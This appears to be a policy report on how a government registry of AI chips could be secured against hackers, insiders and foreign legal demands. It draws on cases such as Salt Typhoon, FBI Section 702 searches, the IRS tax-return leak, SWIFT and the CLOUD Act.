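The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires American phone carriers to be able to tap a customer's line when a court orders it. Each carrier therefore needs a system that lists the numbers to tap. A foreign spy agency could use that list to find out which of its agents the FBI has discovered.

A Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon broke into at least eight carriers, including AT&T and Verizon, and reached some of their wiretap systems. Investigators found that such hackers typically used known flaws in routers and other network equipment. The FBI had been investigating since late spring or early summer 2024, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), and a White House official estimated that the campaign had lasted one to two years. The hackers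 took many customers' call records, mostly from the Washington area, and the calls and texts of a much smaller number of people. They also targeted Donald Trump and JD Vance, then running for office, according to The Next Web's *Chinese carriers were pushed out of US networks*.

Privacy advocates had long warned about building access for the police, and they saw the breach as proof. *FCC Signals Possible Update to Wiretap Regulations in Light of Massive Breach* (2024), by the American privacy group EPIC, says it is widely believed that the attackers exploited the CALEA requirements to get in. The public evidence for this is weaker. Nextgov's *At least 8 US carriers hit in Chinese telecom hacks* (2024) cites an FBI official as saying that at two carriers, the hackers explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap system. At those carriers, they got in some other way, although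 the law had created a system worth stealing from.

The Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, before they had finished investigating Salt Typhoon. The closest thing to an official finding is a White House official's remark that letting carriers decide how much to spend on security had "proved inadequate". The Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that CALEA obliged carriers to secure their networks, but reversed the ruling that November.

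### Breaches in late 2026 and the role of AI

Canada's online system for export permits, where companies apply to ship controlled goods and technology abroad, is a closer match to a compute registry than any of these. Canadian officials learned on 25 November 2026 that hackers had broken into it. The breach affected about 125,000 documents and 4,600 people and organisations (Caruso-Moro and Niari, 2026, *More than 125,000 files compromised in Global Affairs cyberattack*). BIS holds the American equivalent of these files, including licence applications for AI chips.

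The attackers appear to have used AI tools, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026), though the department has not published its evidence. American officials also suspect that hackers used an AI framework called ARTEX in recent intrusions at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture, according to *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026). *China-nexus actor steals thousands of documents in monthslong exploitation campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that in September researchers suspected a China-linked hacker of building custom tools with language models and using them to steal thousands of documents over several months.

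These cases show that attackers probably use AI, but not how much more often they succeed with it. The clearest change is in speed. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, defended taking government services offline by saying that defenders now have to act much faster. Already in early 2024, hackers broke into CISA within days of its warning about Ivanti. If AI shortens the time between finding a flaw and first exploiting it, custodians that patch once a month will be exposed more often.

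AI probably also makes stolen files more useful, because thieves can search large collections much faster. An analyst who spent five minutes on each of Canada's 125,000 documents would need more than 10,000 hours, or about five working years. A language model could sort them in a day or so and pick out the applications that mentioned AI chips.

Custodians can also use AI to look for flaws in their own systems, but this may help Microsoft more than a small foundation with three security staff. That is a problem for proposals to give compute records to a new independent body.

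In November 2026 hackers got into some systems at FinCEN, the Treasury Department unit that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) reported that investigators had found no evidence that the hackers reached those reports or FinCEN's database of company owners. If that holds, keeping the databases apart from other systems may have prevented a much worse loss.

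Private contractors have also had mixed results. In October 2026, hackers attacked a system run by the defence company BAE Systems, disrupting US bankruptcy notices for weeks. BAE says they extracted no data (Kovacs, 2026, *BAE Says No Data Extracted in Incident Hitting Bankruptcy Courts*). If a similar attack took a chip registry offline for weeks, its data would stay confidential, but inspectors could not look up suspicious shipments.

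### What a thief could do with a chip registry

A spy would value the registry for its record of unannounced sites and of companies that own chips on behalf of someone else. The addresses of famous data centres would be of little interest, since they are already in the news. A defence ministry might hide 15,000 chips from journalists by buying them through a property company, but the chips would stand out in a list of 3 million sorted by owner.

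Leaving military chips out of the registry would not hide them completely, because their absence could reveal them, as it could the CIA's officers in Beijing. Suppose a spy agency estimates from a building's power supply that it holds 50,000 chips, and the stolen registry lists 35,000. The other 15,000 may belong to a customer with an exemption. The agency could also use the serial numbers to try to intercept a particular chip and tamper with it, if it learned that the chip was being returned for repair.

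A smuggler would look for genuine serial numbers to put on false papers. These could fool a customs officer who checked the number against the registry, but the chip would not pass a location check that required the secret key of the genuine one. The registry's notes could be more useful to the smuggler than its serial numbers. If BIS recorded which chips had failed a check and which resellers it suspected, the smuggler would know which middlemen to drop and which shipments were still safe.

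A saboteur would sort the list by site to find the few buildings whose loss would do the most damage. An address alone would not get anyone into a building, but BIS also planned in 2024 to ask AI companies about their physical security, and a thief who also had those answers would have something like CISA's chemical site plans. A saboteur who could change the registry might do damage without going near a building. For example, marking 5,000 of Lindmark Cloud's chips as missing could cut off the company's supply of new ones while investigators worked out what had happened.

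Most of this information would stay useful longer than a notice of a training run. Orrin Labs' notice would lose much of its value once its 90-day run ended and the model was on sale, while a chip may stay in the same building for years.

### What limited the damage, and what did not

| Store | Custodian | What one break-in could reach | Age of the data | Could the hackers read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
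| Background files | OPM | Files on 21.5 million people | Back to about 2000 | Yes |
| Chemical-site registry | CISA | Security plans for chemical plants across the country | Kept after the programme lapsed | Probably not |
| Officials' email | Microsoft | Almost any Exchange Online mailbox | As old as the mail users had kept | Yes |
| Wiretap systems and call records | Phone carriers | One carrier's customers and wiretap targets | Varied by carrier | Yes, for the calls, texts and records they took |

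Ownership does not explain these results, since one government agency suffered one of the worst losses and another probably lost the least. The cases show that choosing a government or a vendor as custodian would not determine whether compute records were secure. But four cases are too few to show that governments and companies are equally safe, especially since successful defences are rarely reported.

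The amount of data that one password or key could unlock mattered more. Salt Typhoon had to break into each carrier separately, whereas Storm-0558 needed only one key to reach the mail of 22 organisations. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence pools its telemetry, so it is closer to the Microsoft email service that Storm-0558 breached. Dividing a key between several bodies could prevent a single theft from exposing the data.

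Encryption helped when the hackers could not obtain the key or pass as an authorised user. CISA appears to have prevented both. Even if OPM had encrypted every file, someone with a valid login could still have stolen them, and Microsoft's mail servers gave readable messages to anyone whose token passed as valid. A custodian of compute records would have to protect its staff's logins as carefully as the records, for example by requiring a physical security key as well as a password.

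Deleting old data is a simpler defence. The hypothetical registry would log 9 million location results a day, or about 16.4 billion over five years, the usual retention period for export records. If the custodian deleted results after 30 days, a thief who had access for only one day would find 270 million, less than 2% of the five-year total. The thief would still learn where the chips were that month, but not how fast each company had been growing. BIS could keep a monthly pass-or-fail result for each chip as evidence against smugglers.

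Deletion works much less well against an intruder who stays in the system. A hacker who spent a year there, as some did at OPM, could copy each day's results before they expired and leave with 13 months of them. Short retention therefore has to be paired with quick detection, which depends on logs. Microsoft could not say when Storm-0558 first got in, partly because it normally kept logs for only 30 days, and it had no logs that showed how the group got the key. A custodian should delete location results quickly but keep the logs of who accessed them for years.

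The government's access also needs limits. If BIS staff could search the whole registry, a hacker who took over one of their accounts could too, whichever custodian held it. A cap of 1,000 entries a day for each account would let an investigator trace a suspicious shipment, but a hacker with one account would need more than eight years to copy all 3 million entries. An investigator with a larger case could ask a second official to lift the cap.

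## Misuse by insiders: FBI searches and the leak of tax returns

Insiders already have valid logins, so a custodian also has to control what its staff look up and what they can take away. Since 2019, the FBI has tried many such controls on one collection of data, and government reviewers have published detailed figures on the results.

### FBI searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed US intelligence agencies to collect foreigners' calls, emails and messages from American communications companies without a court order for each target. Some of those foreigners talk to Americans, so the data includes Americans' messages. The FBI received data on only 3.67% of the targets in 2024, but its staff can search that data for an American's name, phone number or email address.

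Each search must be for foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts suggesting that it will find some, and be narrow enough not to bring up much else. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) and opinions of the surveillance court describe many searches that did not meet these requirements. FBI staff searched for 133 people whom police had arrested around the protests of summer 2020, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who searched for the donors suspected foreign influence on the campaign, but Justice Department lawyers found a sufficient foreign connection for only eight of the search terms. In 2022 an employee searched for a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief.

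Few of these searches look corrupt. The lawyers who review FBI searches for the Justice Department blamed many of them on "fundamental misunderstandings" of the test. The software added to the problem by including section 702 data in every search unless the user excluded it, so some staff searched the data without knowing it. A batch tool also let one bad decision produce thousands of improper searches.

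### What the FBI changed

The table gives the main controls and their effects, as the DOJ Office of the Inspector General assessed them.

| Control | When it took effect | Assessed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason for each search for an American | 2019, from a menu; autumn 2021, in the user's own words | Probably helped |
| Staff must opt in to search section 702 data | June and August 2021 | Ended most accidental searches |
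| Lawyer's approval for batch searches | June 2021 for 100 or more searches; September 2023 for all batches | Only two searches in batches have failed the test since September 2023, against tens of thousands from 2019 to 2021 |
| Approval for sensitive searches, such as those for politicians, journalists or religious groups | March 2022 | Probably helped, but some requests waited for months |
| New compulsory yearly training | 2022 | Probably helped |
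| Escalating penalties for negligence | June 2023 | Probably helped, but may have discouraged proper searches |
| Approval for every search for an American | April 2024 | Probably helped |
| Justice Department audit of every such search | April 2024 | Probably helped, but added to "audit fatigue" |

At first, FBI staff gave a written reason for a search after running it but before reading the results. Some found ways to read the results without giving a reason, so in September 2023 the FBI made them write it before the search would run.

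Congress put most of the existing controls into law in April 2024 and added the last two in the table. The law also requires consequences for supervisors whose staff break the rules, according to ODNI (2026).

### How much of the fall the controls explain

| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
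| 2025 | 7,413 |

The 2025 figure comes from a government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. The original count for 2021 was up to 3.4 million, but the government later began counting a repeated search term only once. One investigation, into foreign hackers' attacks on American infrastructure, caused most of the jump in 2021. This makes 2020 a fairer starting point, and the 2025 total is still 99% lower than the 2020 total.

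The opt-in rule explains much of the first drop. In April 2022 the surveillance court called it the "only apparent explanation" for the steep fall in the three months after the change. Many of the searches that disappeared were probably unintentional.

The later drop is harder to explain. ODNI attributed the 2024 fall largely to that year's law, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report*. But the pace of searches must have fallen by at least three-quarters before the law took effect on 20 April 2024. At the 2023 pace, the FBI would have run about 22,000 searches between 1 December 2023 and that date, yet it ran only 5,518 in the whole year. The penalties of June 2023 and the stricter software of that September are more likely causes, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that nobody had analysed the reasons. FBI staff mentioned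 the paperwork, the audits and colleagues' fear of "FISA jail", their name for losing access after a mistake.

Some of those colleagues may have skipped searches they should have run, which would also lower the total. The share of reviewed searches that failed the test is a better measure of misuse. It fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and to less than 1% in the year after the law passed. That year, reviewers checked 9,089 searches for Americans, including repeats, and 68 failed the test. Of these, 37 were typing errors, 13 were too broad and 18 lacked enough supporting facts.

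The controls therefore seem to have worked well against mistakes, but there is much less evidence about deliberate misuse. The FBI ruled on more than 800 cases between June 2023 and November 2024, found negligence in six and referred one employee for a misconduct investigation. In one of the six, an employee had labelled an American as a foreigner to avoid writing a reason for the search. Most of the controls depend on that label, which the searcher chooses. When reviewers checked 10,667 searches that staff had labelled as foreign, they found that 64 were for Americans.

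Until early 2025, staff could filter results by the people a target had been in contact with, and the system did not record this as a search, so the yearly totals are too low by an unknown amount. The Justice Department's reviewers have no direct access to the system and rely on logs that the FBI sends them, which did not show these searches.

### The law after its expiry date

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026, but Congress extended it briefly and it lapsed on 12 June. Existing court orders and the court's oversight of them continue until the orders expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, dates the latest court approval to 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027.

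As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to renew Section 702 through the annual defence bill, which may also carry the Chip Security Act, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). More than 25 civil society groups oppose renewing it this way and want agencies to get a court order before searching for Americans' private communications. In February 2025 a district court ruled that such searches generally need a warrant, but the case is on appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*.

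The 2024 law's requirement to audit every search for an American had a separate end date, also 20 April 2026. The FBI had said it would keep working with the Justice Department on these reviews, but it could drop that promise more easily than a legal duty. A law that creates a chip registry should therefore keep its audit rules in force for as long as the custodian has the data.

### The contractor who copied tax returns

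Charles Littlejohn worked on tax data at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) as an employee of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. Prosecutors said that he sought the job in 2017 to get Donald Trump's tax returns. His work required access to taxpayers' records, so he did not have to hack into them.

In 2018 Littlejohn found Trump's tax returns with broad searches that hid whom he was looking for. The IRS had systems to detect large downloads and uploads. He avoided these systems by uploading the returns to a private website he controlled, then copied them to his own devices, including an iPod. He gave them to The New York Times in 2019. In 2020 he took the tax records of thousands of the richest Americans in much the same way and gave them to ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation.

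Littlejohn's searches looked like part of his job, so logging did not stop him. A log can show that an analyst ran a broad search, but not that the analyst plans to give the results to a newspaper. ProPublica began publishing the leaked data in June 2021, and prosecutors did not charge Littlejohn until September 2023. He pleaded guilty to one count of unauthorised disclosure and in January 2024 was sentenced to five years in prison, the maximum.

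The IRS first notified about 70,000 taxpayers and later raised the total to about 406,000, most of them businesses. In January 2026 the Treasury cancelled all 31 of its contracts with Booz Allen, which were worth $4.8 million a year to a firm with revenue of about $12 billion. Booz Allen replied that it kept no taxpayer data on its own systems and could not monitor activity on government networks. If that is right, only the IRS could have caught Littlejohn, who was a Booz Allen employee. A registry that relies on contractors would have the same problem unless its custodian monitored them as closely as its own staff.

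### Saudi Arabia's agent at Twitter

Private companies have disloyal employees too. In 2014 and 2015, Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East, looked up private account details of critics of the Saudi government. A Saudi official gave him a luxury watch and at least $200,000. A jury convicted him in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

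Prosecutors also charged a Twitter engineer, Ali Alzabarah, with looking up data from more than 6,000 accounts for the Saudis. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia in 2015, soon after Twitter confronted him, and has not stood trial. His job did not require users' private data, so Twitter could have prevented the searches by not giving him access.

A foreign government that wanted Nvidia's telemetry could similarly pay an Nvidia employee for it. One employee with access to the right customer's data would be enough, and Nvidia's promises to its customers would not bind that government.

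### When the boss wants the data

| Control | Careless analyst | Dishonest analyst | Director who orders a misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opting in | Prevents accidents | Little effect | Little effect |
| Written reason | Prevents some errors | Leaves a claim that auditors can check | Staff can write a suitable reason |
| Second person's approval | Prevents many errors | Prevents misuse if the approver is honest and attentive | Fails if both people answer to the director |
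| Limits on copying | Prevent some leaks | Prevent mass theft if they cover every route out | The director can lift them |
| Logs and audits | Detect errors | Detect misuse, often late | Detect it only if outsiders receive the logs |
| Penalties | Encourage care | Deter some people | The director decides whom to punish |
| Approval by a judge | Prevents many errors | Prevents misuse unless the analyst deceives the judge | Prevents misuse unless the director deceives or ignores the judge |

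The 2024 law barred political appointees from approving the FBI's most sensitive searches, to protect those searches from political pressure. The FBI counts only its director as a political appointee. Dan Bongino had not been a career FBI employee when he became deputy director in March 2025, but he could still approve searches for information about politicians and journalists because the FBI had appointed him through its process for career executives. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found no violations of the ban.

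It did find that the FBI kept no record of sensitive requests that the deputy director refused, and asked it to start keeping one. The FBI declined, saying this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy. But without such records, an auditor cannot tell whether a new deputy director is approving searches that the last one would have refused. The FBI's internal audit office had also lost its independent status and its senior leader by April 2025, and had more than a dozen vacancies.

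Pressure from senior officials to misuse tax records has a longer history. In 1972 President Nixon's lawyer John Dean gave the IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of about 200 political opponents to investigate. Walters refused, with the support of the Treasury Secretary. If he had agreed, a log of the searches would have shown only authorised staff following their commissioner's instructions.

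In 2025 the Treasury agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with the immigration authorities, and that August the IRS gave them about 47,000 addresses. One judge had declined to block the agreement, but in November, three months after the IRS shared the addresses, another ruled that it had broken tax privacy law.

### "Show every chip owned by company X"

Suppose BIS holds the chip registry and one of its analysts asks for every chip that Lindmark Cloud owns. The results would list at least 20,000 chips and their sites. BIS could handle the request like this:

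1. The analyst picks Lindmark from a list of owners, which prevents typing errors, and enters an open case number and a specific reason. "Customs found three of Lindmark's chips in Shenzhen" would do, but "routine review" would not.
2. The system counts the matching chips before showing any. Since there are more than 1,000, the analyst needs a second person's approval.
3. A lawyer outside the analyst's team checks the evidence and narrows the search to the 400 chips that Lindmark bought in the same shipment.
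4. The analyst can read the results on a locked-down machine but cannot upload them or copy them to another device.
5. The system sends a record of the request, including any refusal, to an outside auditor at once, so that nobody at BIS can quietly delete it.
6. BIS tells Lindmark about the search after a year, unless the investigation is still open.

The idea for the last step comes from the 2024 law, which generally requires the FBI to tell members of Congress when it searches for information about them. Lindmark might recognise a false reason that an auditor would miss.

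A dishonest analyst could avoid naming Lindmark by searching for every H200 chip in Sweden, much as Littlejohn disguised his search for Trump. Whether a search needs approval should therefore depend on its results. If they include more than a tenth of any company's chips, the system could treat the request as a search for that company. It would also have to combine each analyst's results over several months, or the analyst could collect the records of Lindmark's chips a few at a time.

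These safeguards would not stop a BIS chief who wanted to punish Lindmark for criticising the government. The analyst could cite a real case, the lawyer could approve the search, and the auditor would learn of it only afterwards. For searches of a whole company, the second approval should come from a judge or another body that BIS's leaders cannot dismiss, and the registry should not open without it. This would be slow, but most urgent work doesn't need a company's full list. A customs officer with a crate of suspicious chips could look up their serial numbers immediately, without anyone's approval.

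## Foreign demands on multinational custodians: SWIFT, Microsoft and Nvidia

Strict rules on staff searches do not help when a foreign government has legal power over the custodian. A company with offices in several countries has to obey the courts of each, and may receive conflicting orders from them. SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, was in this position from 2001.

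### SWIFT's second copy

SWIFT is a cooperative of banks based in La Hulpe, Belgium. It carries the messages that tell one bank to pay another, about 12 million a day in 2006, and many of them name the payer and the payee. SWIFT kept a full copy of every message for 124 days at each of two centres, one in Europe and one in the United States, in case one failed.

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT's American centre to hand over records. It used subpoenas, which Treasury officials could issue without a judge. By late 2006 SWIFT had received 64 and complied with all of them, according to *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006) by the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data protection authorities. A subpoena could cover weeks of messages linked to several countries. It could include a payment from Lyon to Milan, because the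 American centre also had a copy of that message.

SWIFT negotiated a two-stage system to limit what the Treasury saw. SWIFT copied the messages that a subpoena covered into a separate store, the "black box", and Treasury analysts then searched it for particular suspects. The Treasury owned the box, so the limits depended on how its analysts behaved once they had the data. SWIFT employees called scrutineers reviewed the searches, and a consulting firm audited the system. For security reasons, the scrutineers could not tell their colleagues at SWIFT the details of what they found.

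The New York Times revealed the programme in June 2006. SWIFT had told the central banks that oversee it, but they considered data protection outside their remit. SWIFT had not told its customers or any data protection authority, so the regulators responsible for Europeans' data had no chance to object for nearly five years.

### What the Belgian regulator decided, twice

The Belgian Privacy Commission's *Summary of the opinion on the transfer of personal data* (2006) accepted that American and European law conflicted and that SWIFT had worked hard to get guarantees. But it found that SWIFT had made "substantial errors of judgement", mainly by failing to tell the authorities at the start, when they could have looked for a European solution. The full opinion called the transfers a "hidden, systematic, massive and long-term violation" of European principles. The Los Angeles Times' *Belgian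 Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law* reported that Belgium's prime minister nevertheless said the government would not take legal action to stop them.

The Article 29 Working Party also faulted SWIFT for keeping a full copy of its data in the United States, which made American subpoenas foreseeable. It rejected the defence that SWIFT was only obeying the law, because a foreign legal duty does not by itself justify handling personal data under EU rules. Otherwise, any country could override those rules by passing its own law.

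In December 2008 the Belgian regulator took a much milder view, concluding that SWIFT had been obliged to obey valid subpoenas and had not seriously or repeatedly broken Belgian law. According to *SWIFT receives clean bill of health* (Van Overstraeten and Cumbley, 2009), the regulator also acknowledged that private companies cannot resolve conflicts between laws alone. Van Overstraeten was SWIFT's lawyer in the case, but Swift (2008) and the regulator's earlier remarks about such conflicts support this reading.

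By then SWIFT was also setting up a new centre in Switzerland, and from January 2010 it stored messages between European banks only in Europe. The American centre no longer received a copy, so the Treasury needed another way to get the messages.

### The 2010 agreement

The European Parliament rejected a first agreement with the United States in February 2010 and accepted a revised one that July. The text in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement between the European Union* (2010) sets out this procedure:

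1. The Treasury sends SWIFT a request for certain types of message. It sends a copy, with supporting documents, to Europol, the EU's police agency.
2. Europol checks that the request identifies the data clearly, shows why the Treasury needs it and is as narrow as possible. The request must also leave out payments within the Single Euro Payments Area, the system for ordinary euro transfers.
3. If Europol approves, the request becomes binding in the EU as well as in the United States. SWIFT sends the data to the Treasury and keeps a log.
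4. A Treasury analyst may search the data only with evidence linking the subject to terrorism, and must record the link.
5. Independent overseers, including one whom the European Commission appoints, review the searches and can block them.
6. The Treasury deletes messages that no search has extracted within five years.

The third step ended SWIFT's legal conflict. The EU made approved American requests enforceable in Europe, so a company that obeys one also complies with EU law.

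Europol's check was initially weak. In November 2010 its data protection supervisors inspected four requests and found them too abstract to tell whether they met the rule that requests be narrow, according to *Implementation of the SWIFT agreement under review* (2011) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Treasury had also given Europol staff information orally, which the supervisors could not check. Alexander Alvaro, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the file, said Europol seemed to be "rubberstamping" the requests.

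Europol had approved all eight requests it had received, though it had asked for more written information about five and had taken 16 days over one (Europol, 2011). It replied that the agreement was designed for bulk transfers, so the requests were bound to be somewhat abstract, and it accepted all five of its supervisors' recommendations. But it never saw the data SWIFT sent and did not know how much there was, which made it hard to judge whether the Treasury was asking for too much.

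The process improved. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2019), found that Europol handled the checks well overall but relied on a Treasury analysis it had not seen. Nobody made sure that Europol and SWIFT received the same request, so if the two copies differed, SWIFT could have sent data that Europol had not approved. Comparing hashes of the copies would have revealed any difference.

Europol also benefited from the programme, so it had a reason to approve further requests. It received almost half of the leads from all searches, according to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), which covers December 2018 to November 2021.

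In the same three years, the overseers reviewed all 29,807 searches, questioned 697 and blocked 114, or less than 0.4%, for being too broad. The low rate could mean that the analysts were careful or that the overseers were lenient. But an overseer could compare a search with the evidence about its subject, which is a more specific check than Europol's decision about whether weeks of messages from a whole region were too many. If a foreign agency asked for part of a chip registry, the person approving the request should likewise see the exact question and the number of chips in the answer.

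### Microsoft's server in Dublin

SWIFT moved its data to limit American access, but a company can often retrieve files from another country in seconds. Microsoft and the US government disputed whether a warrant could require this. In December 2013 a federal judge in New York issued a warrant for a customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft stored the emails in Dublin and argued that an American warrant did not apply to emails stored abroad. The government replied that Microsoft employees in the United States could retrieve them without any American official going to Ireland.

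A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in July 2016, because Congress had not said that the 1986 law behind the warrant applied abroad. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but the CLOUD Act took effect that March, before the Court ruled. The Act requires communications and cloud companies to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it. The government obtained a new warrant under the Act, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case.

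Control therefore matters as well as location. If an American parent company can tell its Irish subsidiary to send a file, American courts will usually treat the parent as controlling that file. A foreign company with enough business in the United States can also face American orders. The Act still requires officials to obtain a warrant or another legal order. It applies to communications and cloud services, so it might not cover a chipmaker's own sales registry, but American courts use a similar control test for ordinary business records.

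A provider has 14 days to challenge an order under the Act's special procedure. It must reasonably believe that the customer is neither an American nor living in the United States, and that disclosure could break the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. The judge then weighs both countries' interests, the penalties the provider faces abroad and whether investigators could get the data another way.

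Only governments that have a data-access agreement with the United States under the Act can qualify. The United Kingdom and Australia each have one, China does not, and talks with the EU had not produced one by the end of 2025. A provider with conflicting obligations under American and Chinese law can still ask a judge to consider the conflict, but under older and less certain principles.

Those principles have not reliably protected custodians. In the 1980s an American court fined the Bank of Nova Scotia about $1.8 million for its delay in producing records that Cayman Islands secrecy law protected. In 2019 an appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to hand over records about North Korean trade. The banks argued that Chinese law required them to wait for a government-to-government request.

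Microsoft's lawyers now acknowledge that storing data in Europe does not fully protect it from American demands. On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's permission, but said this had never happened. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the company as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data." Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU* reports that Microsoft also repeated that it would challenge American demands for European data.

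### The British order to Apple

Microsoft's customers know about the CLOUD Act and can plan for it, but Apple's customers could not plan for an order that the British government issued in January 2025, because the law prohibited Apple from revealing it. The order reportedly required Apple to enable the authorities to read users' most strongly encrypted cloud backups, including those of people outside the United Kingdom. The Washington Post revealed the order that February.

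Apple did not hold the keys to these backups and could not have handed over readable data, so the government demanded that it change the system. Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption to British users and challenged the order before a tribunal, which refused to keep the basic facts of the case secret. In August the US director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new one, limited to British users.

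This British law applies to telecommunications operators, so it might not cover a custodian of compute monitoring data. But other countries also have secret orders, and American national security letters can forbid recipients from mentioning them. If a court secretly ordered Nvidia to hand over Lindmark Cloud's telemetry, Nvidia's promise to warn its customers would not apply, and Lindmark and the Swedish government might never find out.

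### China's data law and the Nvidia summons

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, requires people and companies in China to get official approval before giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and lose its business licence in serious cases. The managers responsible can be fined up to 500,000 yuan each. The law defines data as any record of information, so a list of chip serial numbers would count. The law sets no deadline for the authorities to decide on a request.

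On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had described Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technologies as mature, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. TRT World (2025) reported that the regulator cited the Data Security Law as one of its legal grounds.

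Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, and the regulator published no technical evidence. Less than a week later, a senior American official confirmed that the government was exploring better location tracking for chips and had discussed changes to software or hardware, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). China was therefore right that Washington wanted to track chips, whether or not the H20 had that capability.

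The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China. In August Chinese officials discouraged local companies from buying the chip. The tracking proposals were probably not the only reason, since the officials may also have wanted to help Chinese chipmakers. But Nvidia was already facing suspicion over a tracking requirement that Congress had not passed.

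### A report from Shanghai

Suppose BIS licenses 4,000 H20 chips for a data centre that Lindmark owns in Shanghai, on condition that Lindmark reports each chip's location every month. Lindmark's Chinese subsidiary keeps the list on a local server. The safest assumption is that BIS counts as a foreign law enforcement agency, since it investigates smuggling and can impose fines.

| Lindmark's choice | Consequences in the United States | Consequences in China |
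|---|---|---|
| Send the list without approval | Complies with the licence | Company fine of up to about $700,000, personal fines and possible loss of its business licence |
| Refuse to send it | Fine of up to twice the value of the deal and possible loss of future chips | Complies with the law |
| Ask for approval and wait | Breaks the licence after the first missed report, unless BIS allows more time | Complies with the law, but approval may never come |

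At an assumed $12,000 per chip, the deal is worth $48 million and the American fine could reach $96 million, more than 130 times the Chinese company fine. The difference in fines favours sending the list, but Lindmark would be asking its managers in Shanghai to break Chinese law and risk personal penalties. An American court might not be very sympathetic to Lindmark if it withheld the list, because the company accepted the reporting condition when it took the licence.

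Lindmark could try to create the data outside China. A landmark server in Seoul, about 870 km from Shanghai, could time the chips' signed replies and store the results there. Lindmark could then argue that it was not exporting data stored in China. The Chinese authorities might disagree and could block the replies at the border. The results would also be imprecise, since a 10-millisecond reply could come from either Beijing or Shanghai.

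The pending Chip Security Act would leave this conflict for Commerce to resolve.

### Storage, ownership and keys

Regional storage helped the EU because it gave European officials something to bargain with. Once the messages were in Europe, the United States accepted Europol's check, an EU overseer and the exclusion of ordinary euro payments. But the bulk transfers continued. Statewatch's *EU-USA COOPERATION* reports that in 2015 Europol's supervisors still described a "massive, regular" transfer that was in tension with the idea of narrow requests. Regional storage is less useful to a single company. If Lindmark's telemetry were on a Swedish server that Nvidia controlled, an American court could order Nvidia to retrieve it, and Swedish police could also seize it.

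In response, the French government told the National Assembly that state bodies should use services with its SecNumCloud certificate, which limits non-European ownership, when they put especially sensitive data on a commercial cloud. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French company Thales, runs Google's cloud technology under this model. An American order to Google should not produce the data if Google cannot retrieve it. But S3NS depends on Google for software, which an American sanction or a tampered update could affect.

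Encryption can also prevent a custodian from reading what it stores. Microsoft says customers of its Sovereign Public Cloud fully control the encryption, according to BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle*. Such encryption could protect a backup of a chip registry if Microsoft never has the key. It does not suit a custodian that has to process the data. SWIFT's centres decrypted each message for a few milliseconds to check its format, and Nvidia has to read telemetry to compare faults across customers.

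Customer-held keys also cause a problem for the regulator. If Lindmark holds the only key to its location records, BIS can read them only when Lindmark cooperates. An honest company would probably cooperate, but a smuggler would claim to have lost the key.

### Yes-or-no answers and treaties

The custodian could instead leave the records in the country and export only answers. Each month, a server in Shanghai would report whether each of the 4,000 chips was at its approved site. BIS already knows those sites from the licence, so it would learn little more than whether something was wrong. By contrast, SWIFT's black box gave the Treasury the data first and restricted the searches afterwards.

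The questions would have to be fixed in advance. If BIS could ask whether a chip was in any area it chose, each answer could halve the area left to search. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so 24 questions would be enough to narrow a chip's location to less than one square kilometre.

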